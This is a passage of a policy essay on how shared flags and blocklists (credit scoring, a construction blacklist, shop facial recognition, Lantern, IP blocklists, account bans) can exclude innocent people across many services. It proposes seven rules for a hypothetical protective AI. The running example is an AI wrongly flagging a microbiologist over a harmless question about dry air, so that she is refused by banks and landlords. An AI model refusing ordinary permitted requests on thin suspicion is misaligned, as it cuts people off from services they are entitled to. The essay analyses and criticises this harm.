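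Sharing under Article 75 is voluntary, but the EU is about to require some of it. Article 83a of the new Payment Services Regulation will oblige payment companies to exchange information about fraud, on terms that the European Banking Authority will work out, according to Karyan's *Intelligence sharing for fraud prevention*. Karyan is a lawyer at Salv, which sells software for such exchanges. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the final compromise that negotiators reached. A parliamentary committee approved the deal on 5 May by 50 votes to two, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The regulation was not yet law at that point, because the Council and the full Parliament still had to hold formal votes before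 publication, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

The European Commission's first draft, from 2023, would have protected customers more than Article 75 does. A payment company could have used shared fraud information to stop a suspicious payment, but not to close a customer's account, and the information couldn't have affected her chances of opening an account elsewhere. This is close to allowing request-level denial but not person-level denial. Whether the final regulation keeps this protection matters a great deal, because under a compulsory exchange an innocent customer can't escape a mistaken warning by finding a payment company that doesn't take part.

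In an analysis of these plans, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues against a single compulsory fraud database and for connecting existing national and private arrangements through common standards. A mistake in one of several linked databases might be easier to contain, since the others could disconnect from it. But if every bank can search all of them, a person flagged in one of them is no better off than with one central list. CEPS also wants companies to disrupt scams that use their services before anyone pays. That would help more than linking databases would, because taking down a fake shop protects its customers without flagging anyone.

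### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to lenders. It took the position that it only advised them. After one lender refused her a loan, a woman called OQ in the court papers asked SCHUFA to give her the data behind her score and delete some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

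The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. A company may make them only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent, and usually must let the person contest the result and have a human reconsider it. If the lender made the decision to refuse OQ a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA had none of these obligations to OQ.

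The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, too low a score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the bureau wouldn't have to.

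Under US law, when a bank refuses someone because of a ChexSystems report, its notice must state that ChexSystems didn't make the decision and can't explain it. The customer gets prompt notice, but the bank may know only what is in the report, and ChexSystems may disclaim responsibility for the refusal.

The SCHUFA judgment doesn't cover markers that a bank's staff add to a shared database after investigating a customer, because those markers aren't produced by purely automated processing. However, a company that automatically refuses everyone with a marker may be making an automated decision of its own. British courts don't have to follow the judgment, because it came after the UK left the EU.

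A protective AI's score is a much closer match. If the microbiologist lived in Germany and her bank drew strongly on such a score, the AI's developer could be the decision-maker, and she could demand a human review from the only company able to correct the mistake at all ten services. The developer would probably answer that its customers treat the score as advice, but it would need to show that those customers regularly accept people with scores as bad as hers.

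## Blocklists run by groups of companies

Companies that share private lists of suspects differ in whether they review a person's case before refusing them. British building firms vetted workers against secret files. Shops get an alert when a camera matches a customer's face to a watchlist. Technology companies exchange warnings about child sexual abuse, and each has agreed to do its own review before acting. Mail servers and websites block suspicious internet addresses in a fraction of a second, without any review.

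### Secret files on building workers

Ian Kerr ran the Consulting Association, a small business in Droitwich, England, for more than 15 years. In early 2009 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, raided it and seized a database listing 3,213 construction workers. More than 40 construction companies had used the database to vet people for jobs, according to 4NI's *ICO Seizes Covert Database Of Construction Industry Workers* (2009).

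SHP's *Secret database held personal information on construction workers* reports that subscribers added details of "troublesome" workers to the files to alert other employers. The files covered union activity, politics and personal relationships as well as past jobs. Hunton's *ICO dawn raid uncovers covert database of construction workers* quotes entries such as "active communist" and "ex-shop steward, definite problems" (a shop steward represents a union at a workplace). Some of the information dated back to the 1970s.

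A company paid £3,000 a year, plus £2.20 for each name it checked. Subscribers paid £478,937 in total between April 2006 and February 2009, according to The Register (2009). Even if all 45 employers on the ICO's list had paid three annual fees in that time, about £74,000 would be left, enough for more than 33,000 checks. So the firms probably searched the files tens of thousands of times.

A firm that found a match could turn the worker away without saying why. It had little reason to investigate first, because asking him about the entry would have revealed the database, and it could usually hire somebody else. He couldn't dispute the entry because he didn't know it existed.

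The penalties were small. Kerr pleaded guilty to failing to register as someone who handles personal data, and a court fined him £5,000, as Van Gaalen ICT Law's *Court fines owner of construction-worker database* (2009) reports. Two annual subscriptions would have covered the fine. The ICO also issued enforcement notices to 14 construction firms, six in the Balfour Beatty group, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B UK E-news, Issue 93*. Such notices order a company to change how it handles personal data but carry no fine.

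After the raid, people could ask the ICO whether they had a file. The Information Rights Tribunal recorded that 2,068 requests led to 172 people receiving copies of their data. That is about 5% of the workers in the database, and many of the others may never have learned why they couldn't find work. In 2016 several large contractors apologised in the High Court and settled claims from hundreds of workers. The union Unite put the settlement for 256 of its members at more than £10 million, or roughly £40,000 each.

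### What British law now forbids

The UK government responded to the scandal by consulting on rules against circulating lists of trade unionists, and decided to bring them into force with some changes, according to its publication *The blacklisting of trade unionists*. The rules took effect in 2010 and mainly cover lists that employers or employment agencies would use to discriminate against people who belong to unions or take part in union activities.

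The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers widen this protection through regulations. Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections* describes three kinds of list that the regulations would also cover: lists created by predictive technology, lists compiled by third parties, and lists that are used to discriminate but weren't prepared for that purpose. The government expects the changes to take effect in 2027. In March 2026 the law firm Osborne Clarke was still waiting for a consultation on the details.

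Suppose a contractor buys software that predicts which workers are likely to delay a project, and the software gives union activists high scores. Under the existing rules, the supplier could argue that it never set out to compile a list of activists. The new rules should make that defence much weaker. But MyLawyer's *Trade union blacklists* gives the example of an AI that compiles a list for some other purpose, and suggests that anyone who later sells, supplies or uses the list would still be liable only if they had a discriminatory aim. A contractor that rejected everyone with a high score, without knowing that union activity had raised it, might therefore escape liability, depending on how the rules are worded.

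The wider law would not help the microbiologist, because the AI flagged her over a question about dry air, which had nothing to do with a union.

### Faces at the shop door

Facewatch is a British company whose cameras compare shoppers' faces with a watchlist. Its customers include B&M, Home Bargains, Sports Direct, Farmfoods and Spar, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). Sainsbury's is extending the system to 150 stores. The watchlist contains people whom shops suspect of crimes, whether or not they have been convicted.

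When the system finds a match, it alerts the shop, and staff have to decide what to do while the person is still there. Staff could keep an eye on them, but in several documented cases staff told an innocent person to leave.

In April 2025, a member of staff at a B&M store in Cardiff stopped Byron Long, then 66, and told him in front of other customers that the shop had barred him over what was a false accusation of theft (Shipton, 2026, *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*). Ian Clayton, 67, had to leave a Home Bargains in February 2026 (Carroll, 2026, *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech*). Staff at a Budgens shop ejected Lavinia McIntyre, a former police officer, after wrongly identifying her as a shoplifter. The campaign group Big Brother Watch relays her case in *Ex-police officer wrongly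 flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition* (2026). The OECD's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* (2026) mentions a similar ejection from a Sainsbury's, though the summary is AI-generated.

Facewatch claims that its system is 99.98% accurate, and it sent shops more than 50,000 alerts in one month in 2026. The claim could mean that 99.98% of alerts identify the right person, in which case about ten of that month's alerts would be wrong, or around 120 a year at that rate. It could also mean that the system wrongly matches 0.02% of the innocent faces it scans. The number of errors would then depend on how many people visit the shops, and ten million visits would produce about 2,000 false alerts.

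Neither reading covers people whom the camera recognises correctly but whom a shop should never have listed. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports a former security guard's claim that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons". This is one person's account, but if he is right, a perfect camera would only make the victims easier to find. The group also said it had been in contact with 21 innocent people whom shops had wrongly flagged over the past year. That number can't show how accurate the system is, because most wrongly flagged people probably don't contact a campaign group.

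The ICO investigated Facewatch and closed the case in 2023 without a penalty. An ICO official said the company had agreed to put up more signs, share information about fewer offenders and send fewer alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*. In February 2026, more than nine months after staff stopped Long, the ICO was investigating B&M. A person in his position can ask the shop and Facewatch what data they hold and complain to the ICO, but only after the humiliation.

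There is less public evidence about how much crime the system prevents. Biometric Update reports a customer's claim that Facewatch had saved a retailer with 23 stores £50,000 since 2020. Over about three years, that is roughly £700 a store each year. The figure leaves out any assaults on staff that the alerts prevented, which could matter more than stolen goods. It also comes from a satisfied customer and doesn't show whether the thieves went to shops without cameras instead.

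Losing access to one discount store is a small burden, but several of the retailers that use Facewatch sell food, and in a small town they might run most of the affordable shops. The harm from a wrong entry would then depend on how widely Facewatch shared it.

### Reviewing a warning before closing an account

Lantern is a programme through which companies warn one another about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, launched it in 2023 because offenders often meet a child on one platform and move the conversation to another. A company that finds abuse can share a "signal", such as a web address, an account name or the hash (digital fingerprint) of an image or video. The programme's database runs on software from Meta.

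A receiving company must do its own review, and may act only if it finds a violation of its own policies. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Lantern doesn't facilitate automated enforcement. Companies must also manually review a violation before they upload a signal about it. In principle, two companies must examine the evidence before the second one closes an account.

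Some of the results are impressive. Signals from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be coercing boys into producing sexual images of themselves. He seemed to be head coach at a children's football academy in Britain. Meta reported what it found, and the police arrested him. In another case, Meta's signals helped the payments company Block find and close 18 accounts with suspected links to the sale of abuse material.

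Participants shared 983,602 signals in 2025. Only 6,941 of these, or 0.7%, contained account information, yet companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts. This may be partly because a single link can lead to several users. The file-storage company MEGA manually reviewed a link from Lantern, confirmed that it led to abuse material, and closed four associated accounts.

The number of accounts was much higher in 2024, at 102,082, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Companies report their results voluntarily and keep changing how they count them, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that Lantern became less useful or more careful.

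The Tech Coalition doesn't publish how many of those accounts belonged to innocent people. If 1% did, companies would have wrongly acted against about 315 accounts in 2025. Participants deleted 44,210 signals that year, including 453 with account information, but we can't tell how many of the deleted signals were mistakes. Companies also delete signals when the permitted storage period ends, and the Tech Coalition keeps only the date of removal and the type of signal.

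Before Lantern's launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) describes almost exactly the problem of cumulative exclusion. If several companies act on the same mistaken signal, a user may lose access to services across many platforms and then have to appeal to each company separately. BSR also warns that signals lose context when companies share them. A phrase that looked sinister in one conversation may reach other companies without the surrounding messages.

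BSR found that most participants reviewed signals manually but that others might act on them automatically, despite the rule. Small companies may not have enough moderators, and laws that require platforms to remove abuse material can make a company afraid not to act on a signal. The Tech Coalition has since introduced annual training and compliance reviews, and every company that was due to complete them in 2025 did so. These measures make careless use less likely, but an outside audit of how companies handled particular accounts would be stronger evidence.

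A successful appeal may not help the user elsewhere. Only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. If Discord reviewed a signal from Meta and concluded that the user was innocent, Discord could send feedback, but the signal would stay in the database until Meta removed it. BSR lists slow deletion of mistaken signals as one way participants might fail to provide a proper remedy.

Lantern has also spread beyond social media and gaming. Three financial institutions had joined by the end of 2025, after a trial, and the Tech Coalition is inviting more to apply. One shared warning can now affect someone's messages, games, stored files and money transfers, which makes Lantern the closest of the arrangements described so far to the microbiologist's ten services. But its purpose is much narrower than that of a general protective AI.

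Independent review is harder for a payments company than for a social network. Discord can look at what a user did on Discord, but Block mostly sees money moving between accounts. The Tech Coalition says the payments in the case of the 18 accounts would have been difficult to link to child abuse without Meta's signals and context. This is a good argument for sharing the signals, but it also means Block's review wasn't fully independent of Meta's.

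The Tech Coalition limits sharing in some sensitive cases. When the apparent offender is a child, participants must take extra care to verify the signal and the need to share it, and the Coalition tries to restrict the signal to the company directly involved. If it succeeds, a mistaken signal about a child would reach one other company instead of 30.

### Refused because of a stranger's traffic

Email providers have long used shared blocklists of IP addresses that send spam. An IP address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet. A list's operator typically adds an address after detecting spam from it. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the sender's IP address in the list and may reject the message automatically. Websites can use similar lists to block attackers.

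This works well if each address belongs to one household or company. But *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025), a study by the internet security company Cloudflare, reports that hundreds or even thousands of customers may now share one address. There are only about 4.3 billion IP addresses of the older kind, and the supply of unused ones has run out. Internet providers therefore use a technique called carrier-grade NAT to route many subscribers through the same address. Subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

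Blocking a shared address excludes people for something a stranger did. Suppose one internet user in 1,000 has a computer that sends out attacks. An address with a single user has a 0.1% chance of being a source of attacks. If 1,000 people share the address, the chance that at least one of them is a source is about 63%, and a block would typically shut out more than 990 people who did nothing wrong. In 2015 Ofcom, Britain's telecoms regulator, warned that listing one shared address as a source of spam could affect a provider's entire subscriber base.

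To find out which addresses were shared, Giotsas and Fayed collected more than 200,000 that were probably behind carrier-grade NAT, partly by tracing data routes and partly by searching for technical records in which providers had labelled them. They added about 180,000 addresses of privacy services and nearly 900,000 ordinary ones, then trained a classifier to tell the three groups apart by their traffic. It was right 98% of the time on addresses it hadn't seen in training.

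They then looked at how Cloudflare's systems and customers treated shared addresses. On average, 7% of requests from a shared address appeared to come from bots, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. Yet shared addresses were three times as likely to run into rate limits, which slow down or refuse an address that sends too many requests. This is probably because a crude filter can't distinguish a thousand people who share an address and each open one page from one person opening a thousand pages.

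Individual websites set these limits, so the result doesn't measure the effect of shared blocklists. It does show how often people can be penalized for sharing an address, even when the traffic from it is cleaner on average. Cloudflare's own bot detector, a sophisticated model that many websites shared, examines features of each request and didn't show the same bias. In this case, the shared model treated people more fairly than the websites' own simple rules.

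The harm is also uneven across regions. Decades ago, organisations in North America and Europe received most of the large blocks of IP addresses, so providers in Africa and South Asia have fewer for each user. Shared addresses in Africa also have more users each than those in other regions. A filter can therefore refuse Nigerians more often than Canadians even if it doesn't use information about where people live.

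A user blocked this way can do little about it. She may see only an error message, and even if she learns that her address is on a list, she doesn't control the address. Her internet provider might be able to get it removed, or she could try another connection. A better correction is to recognise shared addresses and apply gentler rules to them, as Cloudflare is working with its customers to do. That would help everyone behind an address at once, without each person having to prove she did nothing wrong. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) argue that people don't choose carrier-grade NAT and "shouldn't be punished for it".

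### What an investigation could fix

| List | Who adds entries | What a match triggers | Does the receiving company investigate first? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting Association | Subscribing firms and the operator | Possible loss of a job | Little sign of it, and the worker never got to reply | None until the raid |
| Facewatch | Shops | An alert, after which staff may eject the person | Staff have a few minutes at most | Complaint to the shop, Facewatch or the ICO |
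| Lantern | Participating companies, after a manual review | A review, then possibly a closed account | It must, but some may not | Separate appeals to each company |
| Address blocklists | Usually the list's operator | Automatic rejection or delay | Almost never | Usually only through the internet provider |

How much an investigation would help depends on what is wrong with the list. It could have helped Long, because the accusation against him was false and someone could have discovered that before stopping him. The best time to check is probably when a shop adds someone to the watchlist, since staff facing a customer in the doorway have neither the evidence nor the time. Checking every alert wouldn't be impossibly expensive, though. At ten minutes each, 50,000 alerts would take about 8,300 hours, or around 52 full-time employees across all the retailers.

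An investigation would have done nothing for many of the building workers. A firm that looked into "ex-shop steward" might have found that the man really had been a shop steward. The file should not have existed even where it was accurate, and greater accuracy would only have helped employers shut out more union activists. Notice and a chance to reply can help innocent people get off a list with a proper purpose, but a list that punishes people for something they were entitled to do has to be closed.

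Most people would accept the purposes of the other three lists, but the lists aren't equally worthwhile. Stopping a man who coerces children justifies many more mistaken reviews than stopping a shoplifter does, but not many more mistaken bans. A wrongful accusation of child abuse is far more damaging than one of theft, and a review can often distinguish abusers from people flagged by mistake. Delays to web traffic do much less harm to each person, so websites can reasonably impose them without a human review, provided that they let people in again quickly.

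A list with a proper purpose can also contain improper entries. A guard with a grudge could add a customer to a shop's watchlist. BSR worries that political pressure might lead some companies to treat discussions of transgender health as a danger to children and to share signals about them through Lantern. A company that received such a signal and checked only whether the user had written the posts would confirm it. To catch the problem, the company would also have to check whether the posts were related to child abuse.

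## Rules that could limit cumulative exclusion

Most of the lists described so far had some way to correct a mistake, but people usually had to find it after several services had already refused them. Seven rules could make a protective AI less likely to exclude someone in this way:

1. Deny requests before persons.
2. Attach provenance to every flag, and never refuse anyone on a shared flag alone.
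3. Guarantee everyone a floor of essential services.
4. Make flags expire.
5. Require human authorisation once refusals reach a set number or an essential service.
6. Send corrections everywhere the flag went.
7. Keep the checks diverse or partly random.

No protective AI spans unrelated services, so these rules are untested. The closest evidence, from companies that ban accounts, suggests that appeals alone would not be enough.

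### What appeals achieve now

Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same six months it counted 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals per ban | 398,000 / 11.4 million | 3.5% |
| Reversals per appeal | 42,000 / 398,000 | 10.6% |
| Reversals per ban | 42,000 / 11.4 million | 0.37% |

None of these figures is an error rate. The lowest would be an error rate only if everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won, and no one else had won an appeal. The 10.6% would be an error rate only if Anthropic judged every appeal correctly and the people who appealed were typical of everyone it banned. They probably aren't typical, because someone running hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. An innocent user has more reason to appeal, but might just switch to another chatbot.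 Some of the appeals may also concern bans from 2025.

Applied to all 11.4 million bans, the two rates imply either 42,000 or 1.2 million mistakes. Anthropic could narrow that range by having people carefully review a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone had appealed. A sample of 2,000 would measure an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point. Publishing the reasons for the bans would also help, since the total doesn't separate suspected weapons research from, say, use in an unsupported country.

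In June 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's moderation, decided its first case about a permanent ban, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board drew on more than 750 public comments. Many commenters said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they could not appeal, or lost within moments of appealing. These complaints are unverified and come from people with a reason to write, but the Board took them seriously enough to set out principles for the industry. One is that an appeal isn't effective if it runs the decision "through the same automated process" again.

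*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram, where she had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. A Meta spokesman said that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that older tools had issued the bans the newspaper asked about. Even if both claims are true, a lower error rate doesn't help the people who are still wrongly banned if the appeal repeats whatever process misjudged them.

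### Refuse the request before the person

Under the first rule, the AI would only decline to answer the microbiologist's question about dry air. She could explain the fan speed and ask again, and the bank and the landlord would find no flag.

This would weaken security, because a patient attacker could keep trying or split his project into harmless-looking questions. A service would therefore need to keep its own record of refused requests for a limited time. It could refuse the person, rather than individual requests, when the pattern had no likely innocent explanation or when a single act was grave enough.

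The June case involved an act of that kind. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board upheld the permanent ban because removing only the pictures would have left him free to threaten her again. But it criticised Meta for having so few penalties between removing a post and banning a person. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, yet each restriction only stopped the man from broadcasting live. The Board suggested temporarily making such accounts read-only. It also found that Meta's slow review of the threats had left the journalist in danger and given the man fewer chances to change his behaviour.

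The rule could fail if a service treats a refused request as a description of the person who made it. Meta made a similar inference in a pending case. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), the company disabled an Instagram account that had posted nothing except a profile picture of leaders of a Romanian fascist movement. The account's name also contained a racial slur. Meta would have removed the same picture from an ordinary post, but in a profile it took the picture as a sign of what the account was for. That inference may well be right about a fascist's profile, but it would be much weaker if a service described three rewordings of the microbiologist's question as "a persistent interest in airborne viruses".

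### Say where a flag came from

If the microbiologist's record included provenance, the landlord's software would show that all three refusals came from one AI company's reaction to one question, and that the company had estimated the chance of a threat at 0.5%. The rule would then forbid the landlord from refusing her on that basis alone. Lantern's review rule already works roughly this way, and the EU's rules for banks that share warnings come close.

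This would do the most harm at services that can't detect the danger themselves. A payments company, like Block in Lantern, may have nothing to add to a correct warning. A DNA supplier could investigate, but it can't recall a shipment if it guesses wrong. It should probably be able to hold an order on a shared flag alone while somebody checks the evidence, provided the hold lasts days rather than years.

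The rule is most likely to fail because of pretexts. A landlord who wants to refuse a flagged applicant can nearly always find another reason, such as a freelancer's irregular income. A regulator could check for pretexts by comparing applicants who differ only in whether they were flagged. If landlords refuse 5% of unflagged freelancers with irregular incomes and 90% of flagged ones, income isn't the real reason. The comparison needs many cases, so a regulator could use it to catch a large letting agency but not a landlord with two flats.

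### Keep some services open to everyone

A floor would guarantee a few services no matter how suspicious a person looked. For the microbiologist, it might include a restricted bank account, a phone number, an email address and medical care. She might still lose the DNA order, the cloud computing and the job platform. Losing these would seriously set back her career, but she could get by while she contested the flag.

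A floor would give an attacker the same services, and someone can buy chemicals even with a restricted account. But a floor also makes other refusals easier to justify. In the earlier calculation, making total exclusion a tenth as harmful lowered the joint threshold for refusing someone from 33% to about 5%. If a floor reduced the harm by that much, the services outside it could refuse people on weaker suspicion without doing more harm than good. This gives people who care mainly about security a reason to want a floor.

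Exceptions could defeat the rule. A law that guaranteed an account to everyone except suspected criminals would leave out the people it was meant to protect. The exception would have to depend on something firmer than a flag, such as a court order.

Someone must also provide the guaranteed service. If the law lets any bank do so, each can leave the customer to the others. If it designates one bank, other companies may learn that its customers are mostly people whom everyone else refused, and treat an account there as a warning sign. Spreading these customers across all large banks would avoid that. Housing is harder to guarantee, because a landlord can't create another flat as easily as a bank can open another account.

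### Let flags expire

Making flags expire limits how many people are wrongly flagged at any one time. Suppose an AI wrongly flags 100,000 people a year and nobody corrects the mistakes. If flags last six years, 600,000 innocent people will eventually be flagged at once, compared with 100,000 if flags last one year.

Meta applies this principle to strikes, its penalty points for breaking its rules. The Oversight Board describes strikes that expire after a year. Meta also doesn't normally give a strike for a post that is more than 90 days old, or more than four years old if the violation was more severe. A protective AI could likewise keep strong evidence longer than weak evidence. The microbiologist's single question might count for three months, and an attempt to buy a pathogen under a false name might count for many years.

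An attacker who knew the schedule could wait. This is a real drawback, although a forced delay also gives the police time and lets defenders finish hardening. If he resumed his preparations and the AI noticed, it would flag him again.

The main danger for innocent people is that old flags reappear as newer records. If the AI company flags the microbiologist in January and her bank refuses her in June, the bank's refusal could start a new expiry period, and a landlord who copied it in November could start another. The period should therefore run from the date of the original evidence, which the services can work out only if the flag records the source and date of that evidence. Refusals that relied on the flag should end when it expires, because otherwise her account would stay closed. Even then, a model trained on old flags might still treat people like her as suspicious.

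### Ask a human before the refusals add up

Under the fifth rule, a bank would need an employee's approval before it refused the microbiologist on the AI's advice. Any other service would need the same approval once she had, for example, three refusals. The employee could phone her and ask why she wanted to know about dry air, which the AI had not done.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar step inside one company. Trained staff review the accounts that its automated systems flag, considering the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. If OpenAI bans a user, it may also close her other accounts and try to stop her from opening new ones, so a reviewer's mistake can affect more than the account under review.

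How a company selects cases for human review affects who benefits from it. In October 2026 Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a movement that opposes some of President Trump's policies, around a weekend of nationwide protests. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that an automated system had reacted in error to a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour. The Oversight Board (2026) asked why Meta had not included the accounts in cross-check, a programme that lets it designate important civic groups for human review before a severe decision. That programme helps people Meta has identified in advance. A rule that applied to every bank account would also cover people nobody would think to designate, such as the microbiologist.

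At half an hour each, reviewing the 500,000 innocent people whom the shared model flagged in the earlier example would take 250,000 hours. That is about 150 people working full-time for a year, which ten large banks could afford. The delay might matter more than the cost, because an attacker could move money while his case was under review. A bank could reduce that risk by holding unusual payments until the review was over.

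A bigger worry is that after dozens of files in a day, reviewers may approve whatever the AI recommends out of habit. Clearing one attacker could end a reviewer's career, while nobody is likely to blame her for confirming a refusal. She may therefore keep confirming refusals even though, in the same example, reviewers would see about 1,100 innocent people for every attacker.

The operator could check for this by mixing in files of people it already knows to be harmless. If a reviewer confirms the refusal in 90 out of 100 such files, her review protects few people from wrongful refusal. The operator could also hide the AI's score until she has written down her own view. Neither measure stops reviewers from being blamed more for careless approvals than for careless refusals. To change that, the bank would have to find out about careless refusals and penalise them too.

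### Counting refusals without building a blacklist

Requiring approval after three refusals only works if somebody can count refusals across services. Her bank and the landlord each know only about their own refusal. Counting them all means linking her records across services, which a blacklist also requires. Even a register that showed only "seven refusals", with no accusation, would give the eighth service a reason to refuse her. A government could also use the register for another purpose, as the Trump administration did with the death file.

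In the same decision that criticised Meta's treatment of banned users, the Oversight Board called on social media companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. It had good reason, since people who threaten journalists often do so on several platforms, and the man in the June case went on posting elsewhere. But such a programme could also spread a mistaken ban. The Board's outline covers how to establish that a threat is credible, though not how to withdraw a mistaken warning.

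There are at least four ways to count, and they expose people to different degrees.

| Who counts | What the count would catch | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A central register of names | Nearly every case | Services or governments use it as a blacklist |
| An independent body that receives coded identities | Nearly every case | Whoever holds the key can decode them |
| The person herself, with a receipt for each refusal | Cases in which she keeps the receipts and acts | People who are ill, afraid or exhausted get no help |
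| An auditor who follows a random sample | How many people lose everything | Most of those people get no individual help |

With coded identities, each service would use a secret key to turn the microbiologist's identity number into a string of characters, and send only that to the independent body. When the same string arrived for the third time, the body would tell the service to get human approval. Anyone with the key could still identify her by encoding every identity number in the country and looking for a match.

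The instruction would also reveal that she had other refusals. The body could disguise this by sending the same instruction about randomly chosen people who had not reached the limit. If 1% of refusals reached the limit and the body added a random 9% of the rest, only about one instruction in ten would concern someone who had reached it. This would require about ten times as many reviews.

Every service could be required to give the person it refuses a signed receipt stating that a protective AI contributed to the refusal. Someone with three receipts could then take them to an ombudsman, without anyone having to keep a register. An attacker would collect receipts too, but he would learn little from them about the number of refusals that he didn't already know.

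The simplest solution is to avoid counting a person's denials across services where possible. If refusing a bank account always requires human approval, the bank doesn't need to know about the other nine services. Receipts could cover people whose many smaller losses add up, and an auditor could check a sample for anyone both methods missed. A company that supplied the AI to all ten services could already link a person's records, so it should be banned from doing so outside the audit. Without linked records, however, a reviewer at each service might examine the same person separately, and reviewing 500,000 people ten times each would take 1,500 staff instead of 150.

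### Send corrections everywhere the flag went

Under the sixth rule, the organization that issued a flag would keep a list of recipients and notify all of them when it withdrew the flag. Each recipient would have to reconsider any refusal that had relied on the flag and pass the correction to anyone it had told about the flag. The microbiologist could then argue her case once, to the AI company, instead of ten times.

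Even if each of ten services handles a correction properly 95% of the time, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60%. The person who was denied should therefore get a copy of the correction to show to any service that missed it. The list of services that receive the correction is also sensitive, because it shows where the person banks and lives.

An attacker who got a flag removed by deception would benefit at every service at once. A correction should therefore cancel the flag without requiring any service to accept the person, so a bank with its own evidence could still refuse.

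Cancelling the flag may not be enough for an innocent person either. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) examines refusals that have several causes. In one of its examples, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, which disqualifies it separately. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high. The family brings them under the limit and applies again, but is refused because of the home.

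Several different sets of facts may each be enough for a refusal. Changing the facts named in an explanation can reverse the decision only if the explanation names at least one fact from every such set. If no single fact appears in every set, an explanation that names only one fact is not enough, even if it is true.

Arunkumar V tested whether giving one correct reason for a refusal is enough to make a reversal possible, using seven sets of rules for software permissions and for American benefits such as food assistance and student aid. In six of the sets, one reason was not enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more. He then asked 20 language models to explain refusals. When several reasons applied, the smaller open models named enough facts to make a reversal possible in 23% to 70% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 92% to 99% for the five leading commercial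 models. The commercial models averaged 84% when four or more separate reasons applied.

Those scores are generous because they count an explanation as a success if some change to the facts it names would work, even if the explanation doesn't say which change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their advice exactly worked in only 8% to 56% of cases. The applicants were invented and the study treated every combination of circumstances as equally likely, so the figures don't measure how often this happens to real people.

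The microbiologist could easily end up in the family's position. At first, all the refusals she faces depend on one flag, and removing it would clear them. But each service she loses can give another service a new reason to refuse her. If she loses her phone service, for example, a bank may refuse her because she has no phone number. A correction should therefore cover these later refusals too, perhaps by requiring services to overlook, for a few months, any gaps that the flag caused.

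Some reasons for refusal can't be fixed. In the benefits rules, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons rested on facts the applicant couldn't reasonably change, so nothing she did would have reversed them. The microbiologist can't take back a question she has already asked, so if the company won't withdraw the flag, she has to wait for it to expire.

All the weaker models did better when asked to list every applicable rule. An auditor who only checked whether the stated reasons were true would miss the problem, as the study's accuracy tests did. A better test is to change the facts the denial letter cites, resubmit the application and see whether it is still denied.

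Arunkumar V acknowledges that listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system can help an adversary probe its rules, but he thinks benefit applicants should get the whole list or at least learn that more than one reason applies. A bank could fully explain the missing phone number to the microbiologist and confirm the biological-risk flag without revealing the reasons for it, as with a no-fly listing.

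Even telling someone that he has been flagged would teach an attacker something. An attacker who hears only "we can't open an account for you" may waste weeks on his paperwork, while one who learns of the flag may change his name. The notice does the most harm when the police are watching someone who doesn't know it, so a service should be able to delay it in such a case. An independent official should approve each delay and set an end date, because services might otherwise withhold every notice by claiming it is too dangerous to send.

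### Keep the checks different, or partly random

The last rule aims to stop the same people from failing everywhere. Regulators could require banks to buy from different suppliers and still not achieve this, because ten banks with ten suppliers could all refuse the microbiologist. *Algorithmic Pluralism*, by Jain and colleagues, distinguishes variety in models, criteria, procedures and decision-makers from variety in who actually gets opportunities, and argues that the first four are valuable only as means to the last.

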